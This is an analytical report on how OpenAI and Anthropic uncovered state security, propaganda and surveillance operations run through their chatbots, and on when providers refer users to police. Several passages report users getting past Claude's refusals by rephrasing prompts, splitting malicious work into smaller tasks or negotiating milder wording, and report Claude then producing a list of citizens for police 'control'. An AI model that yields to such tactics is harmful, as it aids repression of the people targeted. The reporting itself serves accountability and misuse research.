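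Clerical requests are also less likely to be refused. ChatGPT would not help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but OpenAI mentions no refusal when the user asked it to tidy up the status report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places much of the activity the company investigates in a "gray zone" of translation, code changes and similar tasks that may or may not be innocent. One user in that report, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, asked for help writing a proposal for a system to give early warning when people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related" travelled, but did not ask ChatGPT to build it. A model that refuses every dangerous request may therefore still receive detailed descriptions of dangerous projects.

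The strongest support for this argument is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), which describes a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" after a fake persona, Mia Clark. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any other it had disrupted.

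The operators apparently ran a research centre whose local employees did not know they were working for Russians. The operators' main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also seem to have tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The centre's local employees could not have exposed the Russian connection, but the people writing the internal reports knew about it.

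People exaggerate to their managers and exaggerate more to potential clients, so a provider needs outside evidence before it believes such documents. They may also come too late to give warning. A status report describes something that has already begun, and a performance review may describe something that is over. Proposals and budgets are more useful for warning because people usually write them before they act, although many proposals are never carried out. The Rybar documents were detailed and possibly early enough to give warning, but nobody outside the network knows whether anyone acted on them.

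OpenAI also sees only its own users. A careful organisation that did its paperwork on its own machines and never used ChatGPT would not appear in these reports, so readers cannot tell from them how common such carelessness is.

### Officials who use another country's service

OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia. The Chinese users in the June report and the Russian users in the August and October reports got around this with VPNs, which hide a user's real internet address by routing the connection through another country. A VPN does not disguise the text a user types, however. The people promoting the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian, but writing the request in Russian revealed to OpenAI the nationality they were hiding from the public.

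When a Chinese police employee pastes an internal report into ChatGPT, the Chinese state loses control of the report. OpenAI's staff can read it, and American authorities can obtain it with a warrant. OpenAI can also volunteer information, as it did in October to the relevant authorities about the Russian operation and a separate Iranian one. The Chinese government can discipline the employee and order the account's history deleted, but it has no practical way to find out whether OpenAI kept a copy or who has seen it.

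An agency may be exposed in this way even if its leaders are careful. The police user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with Chinese models on their own machines, yet still preferred ChatGPT for editing. In October 2025 OpenAI judged that Chinese government-linked use of its service looked like individual choice rather than an institutional decision. To prevent this exposure, an agency would have to stop every employee from using a convenient tool on a private phone or computer.

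Publishing a report warns the people it describes and anyone else who works the same way, who can then switch to a local model. So far the effect seems limited. The "Dark Clark" operators were still describing their work to ChatGPT in or after May 2026, at least two months after newspapers had covered the Chinese police case. In June, OpenAI also noted the irony of Chinese operators using American AI to attack American AI, and could not determine why they did so. Other groups may have left because of the reports, but a provider can't easily distinguish a group that has moved to its own machines from one that has stopped operating.

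The exposure extends beyond America's adversaries. OpenAI's 2024 reports also covered accounts in Rwanda that commented on the country's election and an Israeli company that briefly posted about India's election. The South Korean bodyguard's questions also went to an American company. An official in an allied country who asks ChatGPT to shorten a confidential memo gives OpenAI the same kind of access as the Chinese police user did, though the company has much less reason to investigate the account.

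The documents also have consequences for the people they name. The police user's reports described campaigns against particular dissidents, including methods that the targets may not have recognised as police work. Hui Bo, for instance, could see that X had restricted his account, but probably did not know that operators claimed to have provoked him into arguments to get it restricted. A provider that finds such a record can warn the target, which a police force investigating its own conduct is unlikely to do. OpenAI published several of the targets' names but did not say whether it had contacted them first.

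## Anthropic's September 2026 report on state security offices and exile groups

Chinese security offices also used Claude for paperwork, according to a threat-intelligence report Anthropic published on 10 September 2026. The report covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which one developer covertly uses another's model to train its own. The influence and surveillance cases have the most to do with political power. The users in those cases include governments, companies that sell propaganda, an exiled opposition movement, and someone promoting a party that had lost power.

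### Chinese police and state security offices

Anthropic connects three accounts to "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to collect posts automatically, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The operation also monitored Teacher Li, the same dissident the Chinese police user of ChatGPT had described attacking.

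Another user, apparently a student at a police academy, asked Claude for a weekly stability maintenance report. Claude refused, but when the user tried different prompts, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The guidance assigned them to categories such as interception before they could file a petition, a coercive summons for a "talk", and close monitoring of their movements and communications. The user may have been writing an exercise, and Anthropic does not say whether any police force received the guidance. But Anthropic treats the ten as real people, and the list could harm them even if it was written as an exercise.

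A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents and civil-society groups abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anthropic regards these requests as the most serious part of the case because they look like scouting before an operation. They could also have provided the most useful warning, since organisers who know a foreign agency has asked about their route can change it or call the police.

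The bureau's own documents exposed it. Its briefings followed government templates, and staff wrote up their method in a manual that included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. Two of the three operations also used the same VPN exit address, but this is a weak clue by itself because a commercial VPN sends many unrelated customers through one address. Claude's safeguards worked unevenly. Claude gave way to the student and also complied with another user over many sessions.

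Anthropic found similar clues about an office that compiled files on religious leaders across Asia, including Catholic cardinals and the leadership of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan. One user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. The office's templates had a heading for *zhuāshǒu*, or "grab handles", a party term for leverage officials can use. This single office produced thousands of investigations a month, work that once required many teams of analysts. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, argues in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making such surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

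The boldest Chinese user tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The user knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated replies as they arrived, and checked the deception for mistakes while playing an expert. It also helped identify people who might be vulnerable because they were short of money, had lost faith in their cause, or had relatives in Xinjiang whom Chinese police could reach. Claude refused requests for covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor rather than a state security officer.

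Most of this is routine repression under standing policy, and it reveals little about any secret plan to keep power. The list of petitioners comes closer to revealing one, because China's constitution gives citizens the right to file complaints against officials, and a plan to stop them from complaining is arguably a plan to breach the constitution.

### Two Iranian units and a shared case system

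Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it attributes with high confidence to two units associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

The other unit, based in Qom, relied on Claude for its engineering work. It built a page that tricked people into entering their national ID numbers, a tool that matched phone numbers to identities, and a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility while collecting social media identities.

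The units shared no code or staff, but both were building software for the same case-management system, Arman. One unit gave Claude some of Arman's source code to build a new web interface. That is probably partly how Anthropic knows that a file in the system contained a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, plus a tab marked "action". A shared internal system is much better evidence of a connection than a shared VPN, because ordinary customers cannot sign up for an internal system.

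Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but wrote much of the surveillance software, which could pass for ordinary programming. In a separate Iranian case, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user split the work into smaller tasks.

Some Iranian users were also preparing for a change of leader. One, at the same location as one of the surveillance units, cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared messages for the Supreme Leader's succession. Another worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a state body with attachés abroad, and produced complete plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral.

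Neither project is a plot, since any state may plan for its leader's death. But a foreign intelligence service would want to know how officials intended to present a transfer of power. Anthropic does not date the documents, so outsiders can't tell how long before the events Anthropic had them.

The funeral planner's account was one of three that Anthropic traced to Iranian propaganda institutions. Claude is not available in Iran, and these users reached it through VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told Claude their locations, employers and jobs.

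### The operation linked to UAE officials

Anthropic links another Claude user, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The user ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" with a standing instruction file. The file called for an operation "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally" and listed senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The Brotherhood is an Islamist movement founded in Egypt.

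The user relied on this file in hundreds of sessions. An operator with an instruction file doesn't have to explain the mission each time, but a single session can then reveal it.

The user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and compiled files on members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists. Part of the work concerned the civil war in Sudan. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts have accused the UAE of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, and that the UAE denies it. The user compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct, borrowed the name of a real Sudanese human-rights group, and wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions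 that neither speech mention the UAE.

This covert influence operation was run on behalf of officeholders and partly targeted the people who investigate them. It used false identities, but it fits the definition of political plotting less well than a scheme to hold on to power at home, because it was meant to protect the UAE's reputation and crush a foreign movement.

### An exile group's files on people inside Iran

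The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, or MEK, is an exiled group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Many of its members live in Albania, and its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), is based in Paris, according to the European Union Agency for Asylum's *Treatment of Individuals Affiliated with MEK by Government* (2025).

Anthropic linked a network of Claude users to both organisations. The users had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist to learn his style. They then cloned his account and used Claude to hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an impostor.

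The network also collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. It used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological profiles of dozens of people.

Anthropic thinks the users were likely directed centrally but could not verify this. Their accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, so Anthropic relied on other evidence. At least four of the people involved worked for official NCRI media outlets. The users shared an AI agent platform called Viktor, which stored lists of banned words and approved sources, and one of them had loaded the MEK's founding doctrine into its memory. The users also sent material to a committee for approval and often referred to the MEK's leaders.

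The movement also campaigns openly. The council's Washington office, NCRI-US, files its publicity with the US Justice Department. One notice (NCRI-US, 2026) announced a New York rally supporting the ten-point plan of the council's leader, Maryam Rajavi. The Claude users promoted the same plan with AI-generated speakers who looked like ordinary Iranians.

Arguing for the plan is lawful dissent, although inventing Iranians who support it is deceptive. Impersonating an activist to recruit his contacts is closer to plotting, because it uses fraud in a campaign to replace a government. But Anthropic does not describe anyone planning an uprising or an attack.

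### A lone operator and hired companies

In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news supporting the Awami League. The party lost power in the 2024 uprising, and its activities are now banned, as the Bangladeshi daily Manab Zamin notes. A program called "fake_news_3.py" sent Claude requests for batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts, which the operator turned into videos for rural viewers with limited literacy. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake".

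Few users state their intentions so plainly, but the operator's statements did not reveal a sponsor. Anthropic traced the operator to Gaibandha District and found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the work. Calling the network "pro-Awami League" is accurate, but it could discredit the party for something one supporter did alone. Anthropic mentions no refusals in this case or in the UAE and MEK cases. Claude may have refused nothing, or Anthropic may have left the refusals out.

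Commercial operators can hide a sponsor even better. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who the agency's clients were. The agency rewrote the same stories with opposite slants for different audiences.

An Istanbul company built a system to manipulate elections in Malaysia, with voter profiles for all 222 constituencies and over 1,000 fake accounts. One request was for a million artificial views to support the sitting prime minister. Claude objected to a dossier that it identified as political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and continued. In such cases, the provider's records can identify the contractor but may not show who paid.

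### How companies share leads

The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about "recidivist activity" on its service, which usually means someone has come back after a ban. Anthropic then searched its own records and found a user producing political tweets in batches of exactly 50 who wanted them to look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election.

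The user applied the same template to shop advertising, which suggests a marketing business more than a party office. Anthropic thinks the user was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but found no evidence of government involvement and could not identify the person.

A company can pass on such a tip without handing over anyone's chats. Providers exchange indicators, such as account names, web domains, server addresses and habits of wording, and the recipient checks its own records for matches. The contents of OpenAI's tip are not publicly known.

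Sharing makes it harder for a banned user to move to a rival service, and it can combine records that neither company could interpret alone. For example, Claude could not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator probably took the image prompts to another company's model. That company may hold records of the rest of the work.

Mistakes can also spread this way. If one company wrongly labels a campaigner a propagandist, the next company starts its investigation already suspecting them, and the campaigner may lose both accounts without learning why.

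Providers also get leads from outside the industry. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic. The user supplied pro-Russian stories to a local radio station, tracked opposition politicians and forged government documents. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. When Claude refused, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The researchers independently confirmed who was involved, a check that most of the other cases lack.

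Anthropic tells the public much less about whom it alerts in each case.

| Case | Attribution | Whom Anthropic says it told |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "stability maintenance" accounts | Police and state security bodies; no confidence level | Nobody specified |
| Two Iranian units | Security agencies; high confidence | Nobody specified |
| UAE operation | Government officials; high confidence | Industry partners |
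| MEK-linked network | MEK and NCRI; central control unverified | Nobody specified |
| Pro-Awami League operator | One person; no proof of party involvement | Social media platforms and other partners |
| Kenyan operator | Unidentified | Nobody specified |

Anthropic is more direct about an Iranian user who compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces, and says that it informed government authorities. It does not say whether it warned the European lawmakers, UN experts, protest organisers or Iranians whose details other users had collected, though it may have done so privately.

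### What outsiders can check

Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they "aren't typical misuse". In March 2025 it made a much stronger claim about an earlier set of cases, calling them "representative of broader patterns".

Providers also have political reasons for publishing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) presents its findings as a way to help others resist "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". A company with that aim may look harder at China than at friendly governments. Anthropic's report does include the UAE, an American partner, and companies from France and Türkiye, but none of its influence or surveillance cases involves American officials.

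Many of the users Anthropic could name had named themselves, so its identifications are skewed toward careless users and vulnerable to deliberate deception. Someone who wanted to embarrass the MEK could load its doctrine into an AI agent's memory and mention its leaders. The employment of four people at NCRI outlets would be harder to fake, but Anthropic has not explained how it established that they worked there.

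Account records can also be misleading. One hacker in the report used stolen API keys in attacks on European political parties, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). The customer details on those accounts would have identified the keys' owners rather than the hacker.

Outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's wording, which is sometimes inconsistent. In its overview of influence operations, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of the UAE case, it says it cannot confirm whether any of the testimony reached its audience. The council meets in public, so a researcher with the text of the testimony could probably find out quickly.

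One surveillance case has much better support. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and attitude to the government. The system closely resembled a product in a company brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. The journalists found the brochure in leaked files from Colombia's military, so their evidence is separate from Anthropic's.

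Other outside research makes the findings more plausible but does not test them. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, concluded that AI had almost certainly sped up Iran's production of propaganda. Middle East Eye's *Rise of Emirati dis-influencers* describes pro-UAE commentators who blame the Muslim Brotherhood for everything from Sudan's war to environmental damage. These commentators are real people, whereas Anthropic's case involved fake accounts.

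Researchers can check more when an operation makes public claims. The Burke Institute, the subject of OpenAI's August report, had presented UNICEF as a partner. UNICEF denied this, and the institute's angry response to press coverage did not address the denial, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. Nobody can check the MEK-linked conversations this way, because they took place in private chats.

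The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeats Anthropic's caveat that most of the influence operations drew little or no authentic engagement. The records are therefore better evidence of what the users wanted than of what they achieved.

### Exposing a government's opponents

Iran's government could use the MEK case to accuse its opponents of deceit, quoting an American company. It could also search for Iranians who had been in contact with the accounts that Anthropic listed, which is the greater danger. EUAA cites a January 2025 news report about two dissidents at imminent risk of execution. People who believed they were talking to an independent activist may not know that they were in touch with the MEK, and Arman has a place in each file for a person's social media accounts.

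Silence would not have made these people safe, however, because the network had already recorded their political views and arrest histories, and an informer or a leak could have passed the files to the police. Contacts who learn of the impersonation can stop replying. Anthropic's report did not name the activist or his contacts.

The warning helps only if it reaches people in Iran. Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), mentioned the MEK-linked network in the summary of its article. RFE/RL's English article, Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*, led with the Iranian state.

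Supporters of the MEK have objected to the attention. Aslani (2026), in *Responsible Statecraft's selective attack on Iran's opposition conceals Tehran's AI operations*, complained that an American magazine's article about the UAE and the MEK overshadowed the Iranian government's documented activities. Eleven days earlier, Kia (2026) had used an OpenAI investigation to criticise Tehran in *Iran's Propaganda Machine Has Found a New Tool*, published on the NCRI's website. Aslani is right that the state is more dangerous, since it can arrest the people it profiles. But the movement has cited OpenAI's findings against Tehran, so it is badly placed to complain when another provider investigates it.

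Providers have good reason to apply the same rule to governments and their opponents. An Iranian deceived by an impostor is wronged whether the impostor works for the police or for exiles. If providers made exceptions for worthy opposition movements, they would have to decide which ones qualified, and their answer could quickly go out of date. The Awami League, for example, governed Bangladesh until 2024. Exceptions would also make it easier for a government to dismiss a provider's findings as partisan.

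A single rule can still be unfair if it is too broad. Anthropic defines influence operations as deceptive or covert attempts to sway people, which typically hide their "origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Dissidents in a dictatorship may have to hide all three to stay out of prison. A fairer rule would allow anonymous campaigning but forbid impersonating real people, inventing news or keeping secret files on private citizens.

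Providers could apply that rule equally when they ban accounts but take more care when they publish. In the MEK case, Anthropic could have given the account names to social media companies, which could remove the accounts, without also giving them to the Iranian police. Publishing technical details of a state surveillance unit carries less risk of this kind if the company leaves out the names of the people under surveillance.

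## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the threshold for telling the police

Providers rarely explain how they decide whether to warn anyone about a user. The best documented decision concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The shooting was not a political plot, but OpenAI has had to explain which rule its staff applied to the shooter's account and how that rule has changed. The same rule would affect whether the company told the police about a coup plot.

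### Eight months from the flag to the killings

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a teenager's ChatGPT account. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence scenarios. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for a referral, and OpenAI closed the account without notifying anyone.

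The teenager then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the local secondary school. She injured 27 others and then killed herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and passed it to the police. About ten days after the shooting, reports such as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned her first account.

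The ban may have left OpenAI knowing less about the Tumbler Ridge shooter than before. She came back under an account that OpenAI had not connected to the first, so a reviewer who opened it would not have seen the earlier warning signs. By contrast, the Chinese police user who targeted Takaichi returned to an account that was still open, so investigators could connect the two requests.

It is harder to say how bad the June decision was at the time, because OpenAI has not published how many other users wrote similar things that summer without going on to hurt anyone. If there were five, the leaders ignored a very strong warning, but if there were 5,000, referring every such case would have sent the police to thousands of harmless people. Nobody knows whether a report in June would have led the police to prevent the attack the following February.

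### The old test and the new one

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the old test in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Reviewers in June 2025 had looked for "credible and imminent planning" and had not found it. OpenAI gave a similar public explanation a few months after the ban. According to Gizmodo's summary, a reviewer could go to the police about a person who posed an imminent threat to others.

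Under the new criteria, reviewers look for an imminent and credible risk, which a user may present without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A user might, for example, spend weeks describing shootings and mention buying a rifle, but never name a place or a day. The old criteria would probably have excluded this user for lack of a plan, but the new ones allow a referral to the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the account it banned in June 2025.

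She also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI was already loosening the rule before the shooting. OpenAI had kept the flagged conversations, so its staff could have reviewed them under the newer criteria, but there is no public sign that they did. A provider that lowers its threshold can easily apply the change only to new flags and overlook users it has already banned.

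O'Leary promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the scores at which the automated systems flag activity. These changes are sensible but voluntary, and OpenAI's leaders can presumably still overrule the reviewers. In April the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

### Lawsuits and proposals for a duty to report

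By September 2026, OpenAI and Altman faced 37 claims over the shooting (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). The company asked the American court to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A few days later, British Columbia also sued in California over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

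OpenAI still controls much of the evidence. The province's attorney general says the company refused to give her government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). An American journalist has published some of the chats, but outsiders can't yet check whether the full record looked as alarming in June 2025 as it does now.

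If the plaintiffs win, the courts may change providers' behaviour more than any letter to a minister. A company could owe enormous damages if it stays silent about a killer, compared with the risk of a complaint and some bad publicity if it reports a harmless user, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to report nearly everything.

In April 2026, no Canadian law required AI companies to report threats they found. In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group in Canada, told The Canadian Press for *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. The details matter here because a crisis protocol could mean calling the police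 or just showing the user a helpline number. British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more. In late September the prime minister, Mark Carney, said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but The Canadian Press reported in *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or something new.

A strict duty to report can produce many reports, as child protection shows. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the national clearing house in the first half of 2026. Software can recognise known illegal images with very few mistakes, but there is no equivalent set of known sentences for identifying people about to commit violence. A duty to report those people would therefore depend on judgement, and fear of penalties would push providers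 towards reporting.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say which countries received the reports or how many led to charges. OpenAI counted 146 government requests for content in the first half of the year, so it may now volunteer information about its users more often than governments demand their chats.

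OpenAI linked to a news report about a Brazilian farmer as evidence that the referrals were disrupting violent plots. The farmer had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. So his detention began on about 20 June, and this referral can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI made from July onwards.

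The farmer denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's prompts, not ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, it is a serious flaw, because a reader needs the answers to tell whether the user proposed an attack or went along with a story the model was developing, and the provider has both halves of the conversation.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that turned out to be mistaken, which OpenAI could calculate only if the police told it what they found.

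### What is confirmed in the Florida case

Anthropic's best-known referral also concerns violence. On 26 September 2026 a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she allegedly mentioned a new gun and a "last chance". The office's deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary".

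The arrest and the charge are confirmed, but whether the woman meant what she wrote is for a court to decide. The claim that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and its reviewers then alerted the police comes from the arrest report. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not publicly confirmed how it handled the conversation. Anthropic's published policy allows it to disclose user data without legal process in an emergency that threatens death or physical harm.

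This case was much easier for a reviewer to judge than Tumbler Ridge. If the arrest report is accurate, the user named a target and a weapon and implied that time was short, so even OpenAI's old test might have supported a referral. The arrest is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a vaguer threat, and weaker evidence of how it would treat a political conspiracy.

### Applying the test to a coup

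A group planning a coup could use a hosted AI service for months without writing anything that OpenAI's criteria cover. Early on, they might ask which article of the constitution governs emergencies, or who commands the capital's garrison. Later, they might ask for help drafting a decree or polishing a television address. To move troops, they might ask for a schedule for 40 lorries, which is ordinary work for an army. Yoon's preparations for martial law lasted more than a year, and for nearly all of that time the danger was not imminent.

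The new criteria help a little, because they would let a reviewer refer an officer who wrote that people would die this week, even if he named no building or hour. But they still require a risk of harm to others, and a coup can succeed without violence if everyone obeys the decree. Few of the political users that OpenAI and Anthropic have described would meet the test. The bodyguard in Seoul would not, nor would the Chinese police user who wanted to discredit Takaichi. The user in the Central African Republic who wanted security forces to act against people falsely named as militants comes closer, because those people could have been arrested or killed.

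A provider is free to share more than its violence criteria require. OpenAI told the relevant authorities about the Russian and Iranian operations it exposed in October 2026, which involved propaganda rather than violence. But the referral rule it published in April covers only a risk of harm to others, so outsiders can't predict when it would report political work that is secret and unlawful but poses no such risk.

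### A billion users and a thousand plotters

Suppose a provider with a billion users decided to look for plotters anyway, and 1,000 of those users were plotting to seize or keep power unlawfully. Suppose also that its classifier caught 99% of the plotters and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else. Both rates are optimistic, because real plots are rare and a developer would have few examples to train on.

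The classifier finds 990 of the 1,000 plotters. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, which is about a million people. The chance that a flagged user is a plotter is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags:

990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001, or about one in 1,000.

Now suppose that the classifier improves a thousandfold and wrongly flags just one innocent user in a million.

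| | One false flag per 1,000 innocent users | One false flag per million innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Plotters flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Innocent users flagged | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |
| Chance that a flagged user is a plotter | About 0.1% | About 50% |

Even with the far better classifier, only about half of the flags are correct. That would justify a closer look by trained staff, but not telling a government that somebody is planning a coup. If there were only 100 plotters among the billion users, the same classifier would flag 99 of them along with the same thousand innocent people, and roughly ten in eleven flags would be wrong.

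Human review can improve these odds. Reading a million flagged accounts at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for about 80 people, which a large AI company could afford. Reviewers would quickly discard strategy games and school essays. They could read months of conversation instead of a single message, and if a user claimed to be a minister's assistant, they could check whether the minister had such an assistant. But if they wrongly escalated only 1% of the innocent accounts, they would still escalate 10,000 innocent people along with at most 990 plotters.

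The remaining mistakes would also be hard for reviewers to catch. A novelist who has researched a coup properly may produce better plans than a real conspirator. Reviewers see the same text as the classifier and can't interview the user or search a barracks. Tumbler Ridge involved one account and an unusually thorough review, yet people at OpenAI still disagreed about what the account's activity meant.

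Nobody knows how many plotters use ChatGPT or Claude, and the 1,000 here is invented. False positives would mostly be people who write about power for a living or oppose their own government, such as journalists, soldiers, historians and exiles.

### Whom a provider could safely tell

When a user threatens a school, the police are the obvious people to call because they want to prevent the attack and have the power to do so. In a coup, the police may not want to stop the plotters or be able to. In Seoul, two police chiefs already knew of Yoon's plans, so a call to either would have warned the plotters that somebody had noticed them.

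A provider can avoid the local police by reporting to its own government, but only at first. In the Brazilian case, OpenAI's information passed from the FBI to the Ministry of Justice. If a warning about martial law had followed the same path to Seoul in December 2024, it could have reached a justice ministry whose minister was later convicted over the affair. The American government would also have gained secret knowledge of an ally's crisis, and could have warned the parliament or decided that it preferred the plotters. The FBI would be a poor choice for reporting a plot inside the American executive, since it is part of that executive.

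A legislature or a constitutional court may be a better recipient of a tip when the head of government is the suspect, because both have lawful means to stop him and a strong interest in doing so. But a party leader in parliament may leak a weak tip for political advantage, and a court may be unable to act until somebody brings a case. The people a plotter intends to arrest need a warning most urgently. They could leave home or reach the chamber early, even without proof.

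If outsiders are plotting against a government, the provider would be reporting the plot to its intended victim. In Florida this mattered little, because threatening to shoot deputies is a crime whoever investigates it, and the case goes before a court. A government without independent courts could use a report of five armed conspirators as an excuse to arrest 500 peaceful opponents. The provider would have contributed to those arrests even if its report was accurate.

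So no kind of authority is safe for a provider to tell in every country. The most workable arrangement would be for the provider to choose contacts for each country in advance, in at least two institutions that do not answer to the same person, and to decide which to use based on who the suspects are. In some countries there would be no safe contacts, and the provider could only warn people whose lives were in danger. The contacts that OpenAI promised Canada will make referrals faster, but they would not help if the contacts themselves were involved in the plot.

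Before it finds anything, a provider also needs to set its threshold for telling the police, because it may have little time to decide afterward. OpenAI's leaders had eight months between the ban and the killings to reconsider, but only about two hours passed between the bodyguard's reported questions and the declaration of martial law.

### The civil-liberties objection

Critics of referrals can object that a provider voluntarily hands over conversations that the police would normally need a warrant to obtain. People tell a chatbot things they would not tell a neighbour, and if they believe the provider may send armed police to their door, some will stop asking for help when they most need it. The risk is greatest for people in mental distress, whose worst thoughts may be mistaken for plans. It is also serious for dissidents, because once a company has staff, software and police contacts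 for reporting violent users, a government can ask it to report "extremists" too.

Supporters of referrals usually reply that confidentiality has never been absolute. In many American states a therapist may or must warn somebody whom a patient seriously threatens, and few people think that has destroyed therapy. The provider's software already scans the conversations, so a ban on referrals would force employees who had read a credible threat to kill children to keep it to themselves, without restoring anyone's privacy. A narrow rule, with human review and published error rates, could prevent some deaths while exposing few users.

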